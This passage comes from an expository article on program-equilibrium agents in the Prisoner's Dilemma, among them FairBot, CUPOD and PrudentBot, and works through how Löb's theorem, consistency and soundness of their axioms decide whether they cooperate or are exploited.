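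Agent 1 also has a shorter proof that agent 2 cooperates, and this one does use the false axiom. PA+¬Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that PA proves everything, including A. PA+1 would then prove A as well, so agent 2 would find a proof of A and cooperate. The conclusion is true, so finding this proof first does no harm, but the same kind of reasoning leaves agent 1 open to exploitation by other opponents.

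### What the agents still have in common

Any two systems that contain PA, not just the two in this example, have a shared base, which is the set of statements that both prove. Becker's (2025) *Non-Wellfounded and Labelled Sequent Calculi for Bimodal Provability Logics* uses this intersection as the common background theory for reasoning about provability in two systems at once.

We can define a proof in the intersection as a pair of proofs of the same statement, one in T₁ and one in T₂. The inclusion is then easy to prove, since each pair contains a proof in T₁ and a proof in T₂. A comment under *Modal fixpoint cooperation without Löb's theorem*, a later forum post, suggests how to write down axioms for such a shared system even if each agent has infinitely many axioms.

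Löb's theorem holds for the intersection because each system can check the other's proofs. If T₁ proves φ, then T₂ can prove that T₁ proves φ, since a proof is a finite text. Becker gives this as one of the laws for every pair of systems. T₂ may not prove φ itself, but the derivation doesn't require it to.

The theorems that PA+1 and PA+¬Con(PA) share are exactly the theorems of PA. If PA can derive a statement from Con(PA) and also from ¬Con(PA), then PA proves it by considering the two cases.

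So the agents need some arithmetic in common. PA is more than enough, and Becker's laws require only Elementary Arithmetic, a much weaker system. The proof as written fails if the common arithmetic is too weak. Robinson's system Q cannot even prove that a + b = b + a. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, discusses the objection that Q cannot verify the properties of proofs that arguments like Löb's rely on.

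The agents must also search in a way that S can reason about. Lines 4 and 5 are steps inside S, so the inclusion must be provable in S, not just true.

These can differ for a more cautious FairBot that searches PA but accepts a proof of a statement only if it has found no earlier proof of its negation. Logicians call this Rosser provability. If PA is consistent, it never proves both a statement and its negation, so the cautious search accepts exactly the theorems of PA, and the inclusion is true with PA as S.

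PA cannot prove that the cautious search accepts every theorem of PA, though. PA can prove, from the way the search works, that the search never accepts both a statement and its opposite. If PA could also prove that the search accepts every theorem of PA, it could prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent PA would make the search accept both a statement and its opposite. Gödel's theorem rules this out.

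So the general argument for line 4 no longer works if a cautious agent replaces agent 1. Replacing PA with another shared system doesn't help if both agents search cautiously. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of Löb's theorem for any notion of provability with properties P2 and P3 from the background section, which concern combining proofs and proving that a proof exists. According to *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019), no version of Rosser provability has both properties.

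The agents might still cooperate. A cautious FairBot playing its own copy cooperates if and only if its search accepts a proof that it cooperates. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) reports the logician Taishi Kurahashi's finding that, for some orderings of proofs, the system can neither prove nor refute some sentences of this form. If one of those sentences described an agent's cooperation, the agent would find no proof and defect. Kurahashi also found that, for other orderings, the system proves or refutes every sentence of this form, and an agent would cooperate if the system proved that it does. So whether the agents cooperate can depend on the order in which they search proofs, even when that order doesn't change which theorems they accept.

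Georg Kreisel found something similar long before anyone wrote such agents. Henkin had asked whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable, and Kreisel's answer was, in Visser's words, "a resounding it depends". Kreisel constructed different ways of expressing provability that led to different answers. Löb then found natural conditions under which the answer is always yes, and an ordinary proof search meets them.

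### Why FairBots don't prove that they will defect

It might seem just as reasonable for two FairBots to defect, each because it expects the other to. Barasz and colleagues grant that either outcome seems "philosophically consistent". One might even try to run the derivation again with defection in place of cooperation, using ¬A for "agent 1 defects" and ¬B for "agent 2 defects". Line 1 would then be:

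□_T₁ ¬B → ¬A

In words, if T₁ proves that agent 2 defects, then agent 1 defects. The code doesn't guarantee this. Agent 1 defects if it finds *no proof that agent 2 cooperates*, and a proof that agent 2 defects excludes such a proof only if T₁ is consistent. If T₁ were inconsistent, agent 1 would find proofs of both statements and cooperate. S can therefore prove only the weaker statement

□_T₁ ¬B ∧ Con(T₁) → ¬A

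and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. In announcing the work of Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire gave the same reason, that a formal system cannot know that it won't find a contradiction.

The consistency assumption is therefore needed to prove that an agent defects, not that it cooperates. If T₁ proved that agent 1 defects, it would also prove that agent 1's search fails, and therefore that T₁ is consistent. A consistent T₁ cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that a FairBot using T₁ will defect, even when it does.

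Whether these agents cooperate depends on which move the program makes when its proof search succeeds, since nothing in logic itself favours cooperation. Critch and colleagues show this with CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), an agent that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and cooperates otherwise. Its code guarantees that if the system proves that CUPOD defects against its copy, then CUPOD defects. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that two CUPODs with the same large limit on proof length defect against each other.

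Two FairBots cooperate and get 3 each, while two CUPODs defect and get 1 each. Many readers of Critch and colleagues expected cooperation to be easier for CUPOD, because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If their proof systems are sound, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, and FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

When FairBot plays CUPOD, neither finds a proof. With unlimited searches in PA, and assuming that PA is consistent, the reasoning is short:

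1. FairBot defects only if its search fails. PA cannot prove that a search in PA fails, so it cannot prove that FairBot defects.
2. CUPOD therefore finds no proof that FairBot defects, and it cooperates.
3. CUPOD cooperates only if its own search fails, so PA cannot prove that CUPOD cooperates.
4. FairBot therefore finds no proof that CUPOD cooperates, and it defects.

FairBot gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0.

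This reasoning doesn't apply directly to limited searches, because PA can prove that a limited search failed, though the proof may have to be longer than the limit. Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome but left it as an open problem. They considered arguing from symmetry, since swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns FairBot into CUPOD, but the proof checker might not treat the two words alike.

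Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) made the symmetry exact in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their proof system is PA with a symbol for each move and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging the moves in both programs therefore exchanges them in the outcome, so FairBot and CUPOD must make opposite moves. If FairBot cooperated, it would have proved that CUPOD cooperates, and because the system is sound, CUPOD would cooperate too. Since their moves must differ, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

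Duclaux and colleagues checked this result with the proof assistant Lean. They also report that Berns (2026) has formalised the 2014 theory in Lean for agents with unlimited searches.

FairBot's cooperation is easy to lose if a programmer adds a test for consistency. One reader of LaVictoire's announcement proposed an agent that first looks for a contradiction in PA and defects if it finds one. Otherwise, it cooperates if PA proves that its move will equal its opponent's, and defects if not. The reader wanted an agent that would take advantage of CooperateBot, and this one does. Another reader gave the argument:

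1. Suppose PA proves that the agent defects against CooperateBot.
2. If PA also proves that the moves match, then PA is inconsistent, since CooperateBot cooperates. The agent finds the contradiction and defects.
3. If PA doesn't prove that the moves match, the agent defects as well.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that the agent defects, then it defects". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent defects.

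The agent gets 4 from CooperateBot, where FairBot gets 3. But FairBot defects against it. The agent cooperates only if PA is consistent, so a proof in PA that it cooperates would also prove that PA is consistent, and FairBot never finds such a proof. The agent cannot prove that their moves will match, so it defects too, and each gets 1.

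## 2013 to 2014: consistent axioms protect their owner from being exploited

Two FairBots cooperate whether or not their axioms are consistent. But players also want their programs to be unexploitable, meaning that they never cooperate with a defector, and this can depend on the axioms. CliqueBot is unexploitable without any assumption about logic, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it is unexploitable only if what it proves is true.

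Two published accounts give different conditions for FairBot to be safe from exploitation. In their 2014 paper, Barasz and colleagues call FairBot unexploitable "presuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound". In the 2013 post announcing their work, LaVictoire wrote that FairBot cooperates only when cooperation is mutual "if our proof system is consistent".

A sound proof system protects FairBot from exploitation, because FairBot cooperates only if the system proves that its opponent cooperates. Consistency is a weaker condition than soundness, since PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent but unsound. Whether consistency is enough to protect FairBot depends on which opponents the game allows.

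### Opponents that always return an answer

LaVictoire introduced FairBot as an entry in a contest between computer programs. If every opponent reads FairBot's code and returns a move after finitely many steps, the consistency of FairBot's axioms is enough to protect it from exploitation. The post calls this clear and gives no proof, but there is a short one. Let T be FairBot's system, which contains PA, and suppose FairBot cooperates with an opponent X that defects.

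1. FairBot cooperated, so T proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
2. X defected after a finite run. PA can check a record of that run, so PA proves that X defects against FairBot, and so does T.
3. PA also proves that X doesn't return two different moves. T is therefore inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, no such opponent exists. The proof in step 2 may be far longer than FairBot's search limit, but FairBot doesn't have to find it, because no two theorems of a consistent system contradict each other, however long their proofs are.

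The argument applies to a FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA). Its opponent might check the first billion possible proofs in PA, cooperating if one of them proves 0 = 1 and defecting otherwise. The false axiom implies that such a proof exists, but not that it is among the first billion. These can be checked one by one, so PA+¬Con(PA) can prove that none of them proves 0 = 1. It therefore proves that the opponent defects, and FairBot defects too.

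A real contest would need a time limit, and a program that exceeds it might count as a defector. FairBot should then look for a proof that the opponent cooperates *within the limit*. If its axioms are false, FairBot might prove that an opponent will eventually cooperate when the opponent would in fact run forever.

### Opponents defined by unlimited searches

The 2014 paper allows a wider range of opponents. Its agents are formulas of arithmetic, and an agent cooperates if its formula is true of the ordinary whole numbers (the standard model). In the workshop version, LaVictoire and colleagues describe agents that consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement has a proof. Such an agent can defect because an endless search for a proof would find nothing. That defection leaves no finite run to record, so step 2 of the safety proof fails.

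Consistency is then no longer enough. The definitions of Barasz and colleagues allow a simple counterexample, though their paper doesn't give one. Let E be the agent that, against any opponent, cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and otherwise defects. Suppose PA is sound and E plays against a FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA).

1. PA is consistent, so it doesn't prove 0 = 1, and E defects.
2. PA+¬Con(PA) has an axiom that PA is inconsistent, so it proves that E cooperates.
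3. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

FairBot gets 0 and E gets 4. A FairBot that uses PA would find no proof that E cooperates, because PA is sound and E defects, so it would defect and get 1.

E looks contrived, but a less artificial agent has the same effect. A reader of LaVictoire's post proposed UnfairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise defects. The reader used it to show that no agent of the kind studied in the paper can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate with it. UnfairBot also exploits the FairBot with the false axiom:

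1. PA+¬Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that PA proves every statement, including "FairBot defects against UnfairBot".
2. It follows in PA+¬Con(PA) that UnfairBot cooperates. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
3. FairBot's successful search is a finite run, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates. Since PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that FairBot defects.
4. UnfairBot therefore has no proof that FairBot defects, and it defects.

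A FairBot with this axiom concludes that every proof search in PA will succeed, so it cooperates with any agent that cooperates if it finds a proof of some statement in PA. An ordinary FairBot's search does succeed, so the two cooperate, but E and UnfairBot exploit its cooperation.

An opponent's unlimited search is dangerous when the opponent defects because the search never succeeds. CUPOD, from the previous section, instead defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. If CUPOD defects, its search has ended, and PA can prove from the record of that search that it defected. The argument for opponents that always answer then applies, and consistency is enough.

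At the other extreme, the 2014 paper's definition of an agent allows any formula of arithmetic. Suppose FairBot's system proves some false statement φ. An agent that cooperates exactly when φ is true will defect, but the system proves that this agent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and is exploited, getting 0. If all such opponents are allowed, FairBot is unexploitable exactly when its system proves no false statement of arithmetic.

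| How the opponent chooses its move | What makes FairBot safe against all such opponents |
|---|---|
| It always answers after finitely many steps. | Its system is consistent. |
| It defects if an unlimited search succeeds and otherwise cooperates. | Its system is consistent. |
| It cooperates if an unlimited search succeeds and otherwise defects. | Its system never proves that a search succeeds when the search would fail. |
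| It cooperates if a given statement of arithmetic is true and otherwise defects. | Its system proves no false statement of arithmetic. |

So the 2013 condition is right for contests between programs that always answer, and the 2014 condition is right for agents defined by arbitrary formulas. For unlimited searches, LaVictoire's post evaluates outcomes assuming that PA, PA+1 and the later systems in the sequence are all consistent. This assumption protects a FairBot that uses PA from being exploited by E, because if PA proved that E cooperates, PA would prove its own inconsistency, and PA+1 would then be inconsistent.

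### A FairBot with inconsistent axioms

A FairBot with inconsistent axioms and an unlimited search cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, which gets 4 while the FairBot gets 0. One reader of the 2013 post remarked that this FairBot "is just CooperateBot" and that the rational move against it is to defect.

Two inconsistent FairBots cooperate with each other and get 3 each. Each finds a proof that the other cooperates, although its axioms also prove that the other defects. An inconsistent FairBot also gets 3 against a FairBot with good axioms, so a programmer who tested it only against other FairBots would see nothing wrong. A match against DefectBot would reveal the fault, but not the false axiom in PA+¬Con(PA), because that system is consistent and its FairBot defects against DefectBot.

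If FairBot's proof search is limited, inconsistent axioms may do no harm in practice. Suppose FairBot finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, but the opponent defects. Combining that proof with the record of the opponent's run gives a contradiction not much longer than the two together. If the system's shortest contradiction is longer than that, FairBot cannot make this mistake and is as safe as it would be with consistent axioms.

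None of these arguments requires the opponent's axioms to be consistent. If agent B has bad axioms, B may be exploited, but a FairBot whose own axioms are sound still cooperates only with agents that cooperate with it.

### An assumption that the agent never uses

FairBot doesn't need to prove that its axioms are consistent, and its code never refers to their consistency. The programmer assumes they are consistent when predicting how well FairBot will do. A reader of *AI cooperation in practice* made the same distinction in 2010, between what a proof checker can do and what we can show "from the outside" about it.

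An agent that tried to prove its own safety would run into Gödel's theorem. For a FairBot with an unlimited search in T, consider the statement "FairBot is never exploited by an opponent that always answers". PA can prove that this statement is equivalent to Con(T):

- If T is consistent, FairBot is safe. This is the three-step argument above, which PA can carry out.
- If T is inconsistent, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot and is exploited.

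So if T is consistent, it cannot prove that its own FairBot is safe, but a programmer who accepts that T is consistent can immediately conclude that FairBot is safe.

The equivalence is also relevant to an open problem in the 2014 paper. Barasz and colleagues suggest studying an agent that cooperates only if some formal system proves that the opponent cooperates and is unexploitable, "given the consistency of some other formal system". Without that qualification, proving that an opposing FairBot is unexploitable would also require proving that its axioms are consistent. FairBot itself does not need such a proof, since it checks only what the opponent will do against it.

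### Does this only move the problem to the programmer?

One could object that the programmer now has the same problem the agents had. PA+1 proves PA consistent only because PA's consistency is one of its axioms. Proving PA+1 consistent in the same way would require PA+2, and so on without end.

The reply is that everyone who relies on mathematics makes this assumption. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent must believe its logic is sound to act confidently on anything it proves. The logic cannot prove its own soundness, so the belief has to come from outside it. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge relies on arithmetic in the same way. FairBot's programmer has to trust FairBot's axioms, but would also have to trust them to use their theorems for anything else.

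This reply gives no reason to trust PA rather than PA+¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, both systems are, so consistency alone cannot decide between them. In the 2010 discussion, one participant doubted that it was clear what it means for PA's consistency to be true, since adding an axiom that PA is inconsistent produces no contradiction. Another replied that nobody could write down a proof of a contradiction in PA, and that if somebody could, "we'd all be screwed". The second participant admitted that it was somewhat Platonic to believe that a system of equations either has a whole-number solution or doesn't, but was unwilling to give up that belief.

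In a game where every program answers in finite time, FairBot is safe with either system, so the dispute doesn't affect its safety. The dispute does matter against E, whose move depends on whether PA is consistent. Barasz and colleagues settle it by defining each agent's move by what is true of the ordinary whole numbers. Anyone who doubts that there is a fact about PA's consistency must also doubt that there is a fact about what E does.

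The consistency of PA has been challenged. *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic*, a forum post, describes how the mathematician Edward Nelson tried to derive a contradiction in PA. He constructed a system that is almost a fragment of PA and tried to show that PA proves it both consistent and inconsistent. The post expresses doubt about the proof and suggests that Nelson may have shown only that the smaller system was something close to omega-inconsistent. An omega-inconsistent system proves that some number has a property, but also proves of each particular number that it lacks the property. PA+¬Con(PA) is omega-inconsistent in this way, where the property is coding a contradiction in PA. As the FairBot examples show, an omega-inconsistent system can still be safe against every opponent that answers in finite time.

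Nelson withdrew the claim in 2011 after Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk found an error. If it had been correct, a FairBot that used PA would have cooperated with everyone once its search limit was high enough to reach the contradiction. Switching to a weaker arithmetic might not have helped, since according to the post the contradiction would also have affected much weaker systems.

So the objection is right that an assumption remains, but that assumption is much easier to accept than the original requirement that the agents prove each other's systems consistent, which no two consistent systems can meet. FairBot's programmer needs only good reasons to trust one system, chosen in advance, and those reasons don't have to be proofs in that system. The programmer can also reduce the risk by choosing few axioms. PA is enough for cooperation with any FairBot whose system contains PA, so adding axioms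 brings no more such partners, and any added axiom might be false.

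## 2013: PrudentBot must prove its opponent's axioms consistent

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it would get 4 by defecting. The researchers who named FairBot thought this was a fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot often has to prove that its opponent's axioms are consistent before it can cooperate, so the original worry is partly right for this agent.

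### Why cooperating with CooperateBot seemed a fault

Barasz and colleagues argue that FairBot's refusal to exploit CooperateBot, which always cooperates, may seem decent because we picture CooperateBot as a person. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus whose host is deciding whether to go out. The virus's "choice" is whether to mutate and put the host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a large outbreak. It almost certainly won't mutate this way, whatever the host does, and nobody would go out and infect their friends in return.

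The example assumes that the virus can't predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. If it could, negotiating with it might make sense. The example also assumes that the host cares less about viruses than about friends. If it cared about both equally, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. LaVictoire made the same point about rocks in the post that announced the work of Barasz and colleagues. Any natural process that doesn't predict an agent's actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and the agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

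One reader of the post showed that exploiting CooperateBot can lose an agent points against other opponents. The reader's example was a series of agents with CooperateBot at level 0. Each higher-level agent simulates its opponent playing against the agent one level down and copies the opponent's move. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the level 1 agent cooperates with FairBot. The same happens at each higher level, so FairBot gets 3 every time. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 4 at level 0, but the level 1 agent copies that defection, and PrudentBot gets 1 at every level above 0. LaVictoire accepted the example but was content to defect against the whole series, unless the higher levels turned out to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thought occur naturally.

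### The 2012 agents that climb from PA to PA+3

LaVictoire had already tried to build such an agent in 2012. His agent, Masquerade, works out what would happen if it played as DefectBot or as a FairBot. It then imitates whichever does better, after checking that the opponent will treat it the same way it would treat that agent.

The 2012 FairBot was more complicated than the later one. It searched PA, then PA+1, then PA+2 and so on, looking in each system first for a proof that the opponent cooperates and then for a proof that the opponent defects. It copied the first move it could prove. So a proof that this FairBot cooperates must show that it didn't find a proof of defection earlier. Masquerade and this FairBot couldn't establish mutual cooperation until they reached PA+3.

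LaVictoire's argument relied on PA+3 proving that the weaker systems hadn't proved the opposite conclusion. A reader asked how it could, since a proof of the opposite conclusion would make PA+3 inconsistent, and PA+3 cannot assume its own consistency. Another reader supplied a longer argument for this step, which LaVictoire accepted. But Masquerade still doesn't cooperate with the simpler FairBot that searches only for proofs in PA. LaVictoire and his colleagues found nothing better until after two of them, Barasz and Herreshoff, wrote a program that computes the outcome of such matches.

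### PrudentBot and its four basic matches

Against an opponent X, PrudentBot follows this rule:

> If PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The first condition is FairBot's, and it makes PrudentBot unexploitable if PA is sound. The second tests whether the opponent can be exploited, and an agent that cooperates even with DefectBot fails it.

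**DefectBot.** If PA is consistent, PrudentBot's first search fails, as FairBot's does, and PrudentBot defects. PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it can prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

**CooperateBot.** The first search succeeds. The second fails if PA+1 is sound, because CooperateBot does not defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects and gets 4.

**FairBot.** Let F mean that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and P that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. The box stands for provability in PA.

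1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and the axiom Con(PA) rules this out.
2. PA proves that PA+1 proves this, since the proof in line 1 is a finite text that PA can check.
3. PA ⊢ □F → P, from PrudentBot's code and line 2.
4. PA ⊢ □P → F, from FairBot's code.
5. PA ⊢ F ∧ P, by Löb's theorem, exactly as for two FairBots.

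**Another PrudentBot.** The same five lines work with a second PrudentBot in place of FairBot. Line 1 is then the claim that PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, as established in the first match.

| PrudentBot's opponent | PrudentBot's move | PrudentBot's payoff | First system in the sequence that proves this move |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | Cooperate | 3 | PA |
| FairBot | Cooperate | 3 | PA |
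| DefectBot | Defect | 1 | PA+1 |
| CooperateBot | Defect | 4 | PA+2 |

The last row requires PA+2 because one must show that a search in PA+1 fails.

PrudentBot's move depends partly on how its opponent plays against a third agent, DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues define a *modal agent* as one whose move depends only on which statements about its opponent's moves are provable. These can be moves against the agent itself or against certain simpler agents. An agent that refers to no simpler agents, such as FairBot, has rank 0. PrudentBot does not have rank 0 because it refers to DefectBot.

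*Theorem 4.10.* If X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

FairBot cooperates with an agent X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves this, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and PA can prove that it does. PA can also prove that CooperateBot cooperates with X. If X has rank 0, its move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's move against X, so it must treat the two bots alike. Therefore no agent of rank 0 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot.

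### Proving defection is harder than proving cooperation

For many opponents, passing the DefectBot test is the same thing as having axioms that PrudentBot can prove consistent. Take a FairBot that uses a system T containing PA. It cooperates with DefectBot exactly when T proves that DefectBot cooperates. T also proves that DefectBot defects, so this happens exactly when T is inconsistent. PA can carry out this reasoning and therefore proves

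(the FairBot using T defects against DefectBot) ↔ Con(T).

To cooperate with this FairBot, PrudentBot must find a proof of the left side in PA+1, which amounts to a proof of Con(T).

A more general version of this result explains why no modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate with it. One reader thought at first that PrudentBot could, and the reader who had proposed UnfairBot replied that PA would then have to prove that one of PrudentBot's searches fails, and so prove its own consistency. The argument for any modal agent X runs as follows:

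1. If PA were inconsistent, all of X's proof searches would succeed. X would then make one fixed move, m, whoever the opponent was. PA can prove this conditional statement.
2. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
3. UnfairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X defects against UnfairBot.
4. One of these two moves differs from m. If PA proved both, it would prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

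The same reasoning shows that if PA proves that a modal agent cooperates with one opponent, PA cannot prove that the agent defects against any other. This is why PrudentBot needs a second system. Barasz and colleagues remark that a PrudentBot that ran both searches in the same system could not cooperate with its copy. If that system were PA, PrudentBot could not cooperate with any modal agent, because PA would have to prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

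### PrudentBots of different strength

A reader of the post by Barasz and colleagues asked whether two PrudentBots cooperate if they use theories of different strength. LaVictoire answered "Yes!" and said they had checked it formally and by computer, but then edited his reply to say that it was "a little more complicated". The two cooperate if and only if the system each uses for the DefectBot test can prove the consistency of the system the other uses to prove cooperation.

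A derivation follows from the definitions, though LaVictoire didn't write one out. Let PrudentBot(a,b) be the version that uses PA+a to prove that its opponent cooperates and PA+b for the DefectBot test. The original is PrudentBot(0,1). Suppose PrudentBot(a,b) plays PrudentBot(c,d) and all the systems in the sequence are sound.

1. PrudentBot(c,d) cooperates with DefectBot only if both its searches succeed. The second looks for a proof that DefectBot defects against DefectBot, which is easy to find. The first looks for a proof in PA+c that DefectBot cooperates, and such a proof exists only if PA+c is inconsistent.
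2. So PA proves that PrudentBot(c,d) defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+c is consistent.
3. PrudentBot(c,d) therefore passes the test if and only if PA+b proves Con(PA+c).
4. If b is greater than c, this is one of the axioms of PA+b or follows from them. If b is not greater than c, then PA+c contains PA+b, and a proof of Con(PA+c) in PA+b would also be a proof in PA+c of its own consistency. So the test succeeds exactly when b > c.
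5. By the same argument, PrudentBot(a,b) passes its opponent's test exactly when d > a.
6. If both tests succeed, PA can verify that they do. Each agent then cooperates exactly when it proves that the other cooperates, so they behave like FairBots that use PA+a and PA+c. With PA as the shared base system, both cooperate.
7. If either test fails, the agent that ran it defects. The other agent's system is sound, so it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, and it defects too.

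The condition for mutual cooperation is therefore b > c and d > a.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's test | Second agent's test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | (0,1) | 1 > 0, passes | 1 > 0, passes | Both cooperate |
| (0,1) | (1,2) | 1 > 1, fails | 2 > 0, passes | Both defect |
| (0,100) | (0,1) | 100 > 0, passes | 1 > 0, passes | Both cooperate |
| (0,100) | (99,1000) | 100 > 99, passes | 1000 > 0, passes | Both cooperate |

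In the second row, the two agents get 1 each, even though each cooperates with its own copy, all their axioms are true, and they differ by only one step in each system. This result surprised the reader, who noted that FairBots don't have this problem.

Two PrudentBots can satisfy their mutual consistency requirement, even though two consistent systems cannot prove each other consistent, because the requirement involves four systems. Each agent has a cooperation system and a test system, and its test system proves the other agent's cooperation system consistent. The test systems themselves need not be proved consistent, because showing that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot only requires showing that the first of its two searches fails.

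If each agent used a single system for both searches, then a = b and c = d, and the condition would become a > c and c > a, which is the impossible demand from the original worry. But only one of the agents needs two systems of different strength. PrudentBot(1,1) cannot cooperate with a copy of itself, but it cooperates with PrudentBot(0,2), since 2 > 1 and 1 > 0.

### A false axiom passes and a true one fails

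A comment under the 2013 post notes that PrudentBot doesn't cooperate with a FairBot that uses PA+1. The comment doesn't cover a FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA), which has the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, but the result of that match also follows from the definitions. Both derivations are below.

Against the FairBot with the false axiom:

1. This FairBot defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent.
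2. PA+1 proves that PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent, by the argument from Gödel's second theorem in the background section.
3. PrudentBot's test succeeds, and PA can verify this. From here on the two agents behave like two FairBots whose systems both contain PA.
4. Both cooperate and get 3.

Against the FairBot that uses PA+1:

1. This FairBot defects against DefectBot if and only if PA+1 is consistent.
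2. PrudentBot runs its test in PA+1, which cannot prove its own consistency. The test fails and PrudentBot defects.
3. PA+1 is sound, so this FairBot finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates. It defects, and both get 1.

UnfairBot exploits the FairBot with the false axiom, while the FairBot that PrudentBot rejects is safe if PA is sound. PrudentBot's test depends on how strong an opponent's axioms are, not on whether they are true. PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, so it has no more consistency strength than PA, whereas PA+1 has more.

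The test does detect a FairBot whose axioms are inconsistent. Such a FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 has no proof that it defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and gets a payoff of 4.

An agent can also fail the test while using only PA. A comment in the forum thread *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates if PA proves that *PA proves* that its opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, this search succeeds in exactly the same cases as FairBot's. But proving that the agent defects against DefectBot requires proving that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. This is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, so PA+1 cannot prove it. PrudentBot therefore defects against this agent, although it cooperates with FairBot. PrudentBot(0,2) would cooperate with both.

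### A stronger second system

To fix this, LaVictoire proposed keeping PA for proving cooperation and using PA+N, for some large N, for the DefectBot test. He saw no simple downside. A reader suggested going further and using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, perhaps with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. The reply was that this would be even better in practice, but the modal formalism could not express it.

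ZFC proves that PA and every system PA+n are consistent. A PrudentBot with PA as its first system and ZFC as its second would therefore cooperate with a FairBot that uses PA or any PA+n.

The programmer takes little risk by choosing a strong second system. PrudentBot never cooperates without a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates, so its protection against defectors depends only on PA. If the second system were inconsistent, every opponent would pass the test, and PrudentBot would behave like FairBot and get 3 from CooperateBot instead of 4.

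No choice of second system removes the limit, though. If PrudentBot tests its opponents in a consistent system S, a FairBot that uses S fails the test, because S cannot prove Con(S). For example, a PrudentBot that tests opponents in ZFC defects against a FairBot that uses ZFC.

A stronger second system also doesn't help PrudentBot against UnfairBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent defects. PA cannot prove that PrudentBot defects, whatever system PrudentBot uses for its test, so both bots defect and get 1. DefectBot gets 4 from UnfairBot because it is easy to prove that DefectBot defects.

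Barasz and colleagues describe another obstacle, a family of agents called WaitFairBot. For each number K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates. In their notation,

[WaitFairBot_K(X) = C] ↔ ¬□^(K+1)⊥ ∧ □(¬□^K⊥ → [X(WaitFairBot_K) = C]),

where □^K stands for K boxes in a row. The first half states that PA+K is consistent, and the second that PA+K proves that X cooperates.

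WaitFairBot_K reverses FairBot's difficulty. PA easily proves that it defects against DefectBot, because it would cooperate only if PA+K were consistent and also proved that DefectBot cooperates, which is impossible. But any proof that WaitFairBot_K cooperates with someone is also a proof that PA+K is consistent. PrudentBot(0,b) searches for a proof of cooperation in PA, where none exists, so it defects against every WaitFairBot, however large b is.

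Raising the first number does help. PrudentBot(a,b) cooperates with WaitFairBot_K if a is greater than K:

1. Suppose PA+K proves that PrudentBot cooperates. PA+a can check this proof and also proves that PA+K is consistent, so it proves that WaitFairBot_K cooperates.
2. WaitFairBot_K passes the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot cooperates.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2. By Löb's theorem, PA+K proves that PrudentBot cooperates, and both agents cooperate.

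But a larger first number prevents cooperation with other PrudentBots. PrudentBot(5,100) cooperates with the WaitFairBots from K = 0 to K = 4 but not with the original PrudentBot(0,1), whose test system would have to prove PA+5 consistent. Whatever numbers the programmer chooses, there is a WaitFairBot with a larger K that PrudentBot can't cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot has this limitation, though they only sketch the proof because the full version was too long for the paper.

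One reader wondered whether an agent should cooperate with opponents it can prove nothing about. LaVictoire thought this would encourage programmers to write incomprehensible agents that defect. The reader objected that the opposite policy means defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than you. LaVictoire replied that a powerful agent can still respond to simple proofs as soon as it finds them and use its stronger systems only when it has to. He described the policy as defecting against opponents whose code keeps you from working out how they will treat you.

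### Trying to do without DefectBot

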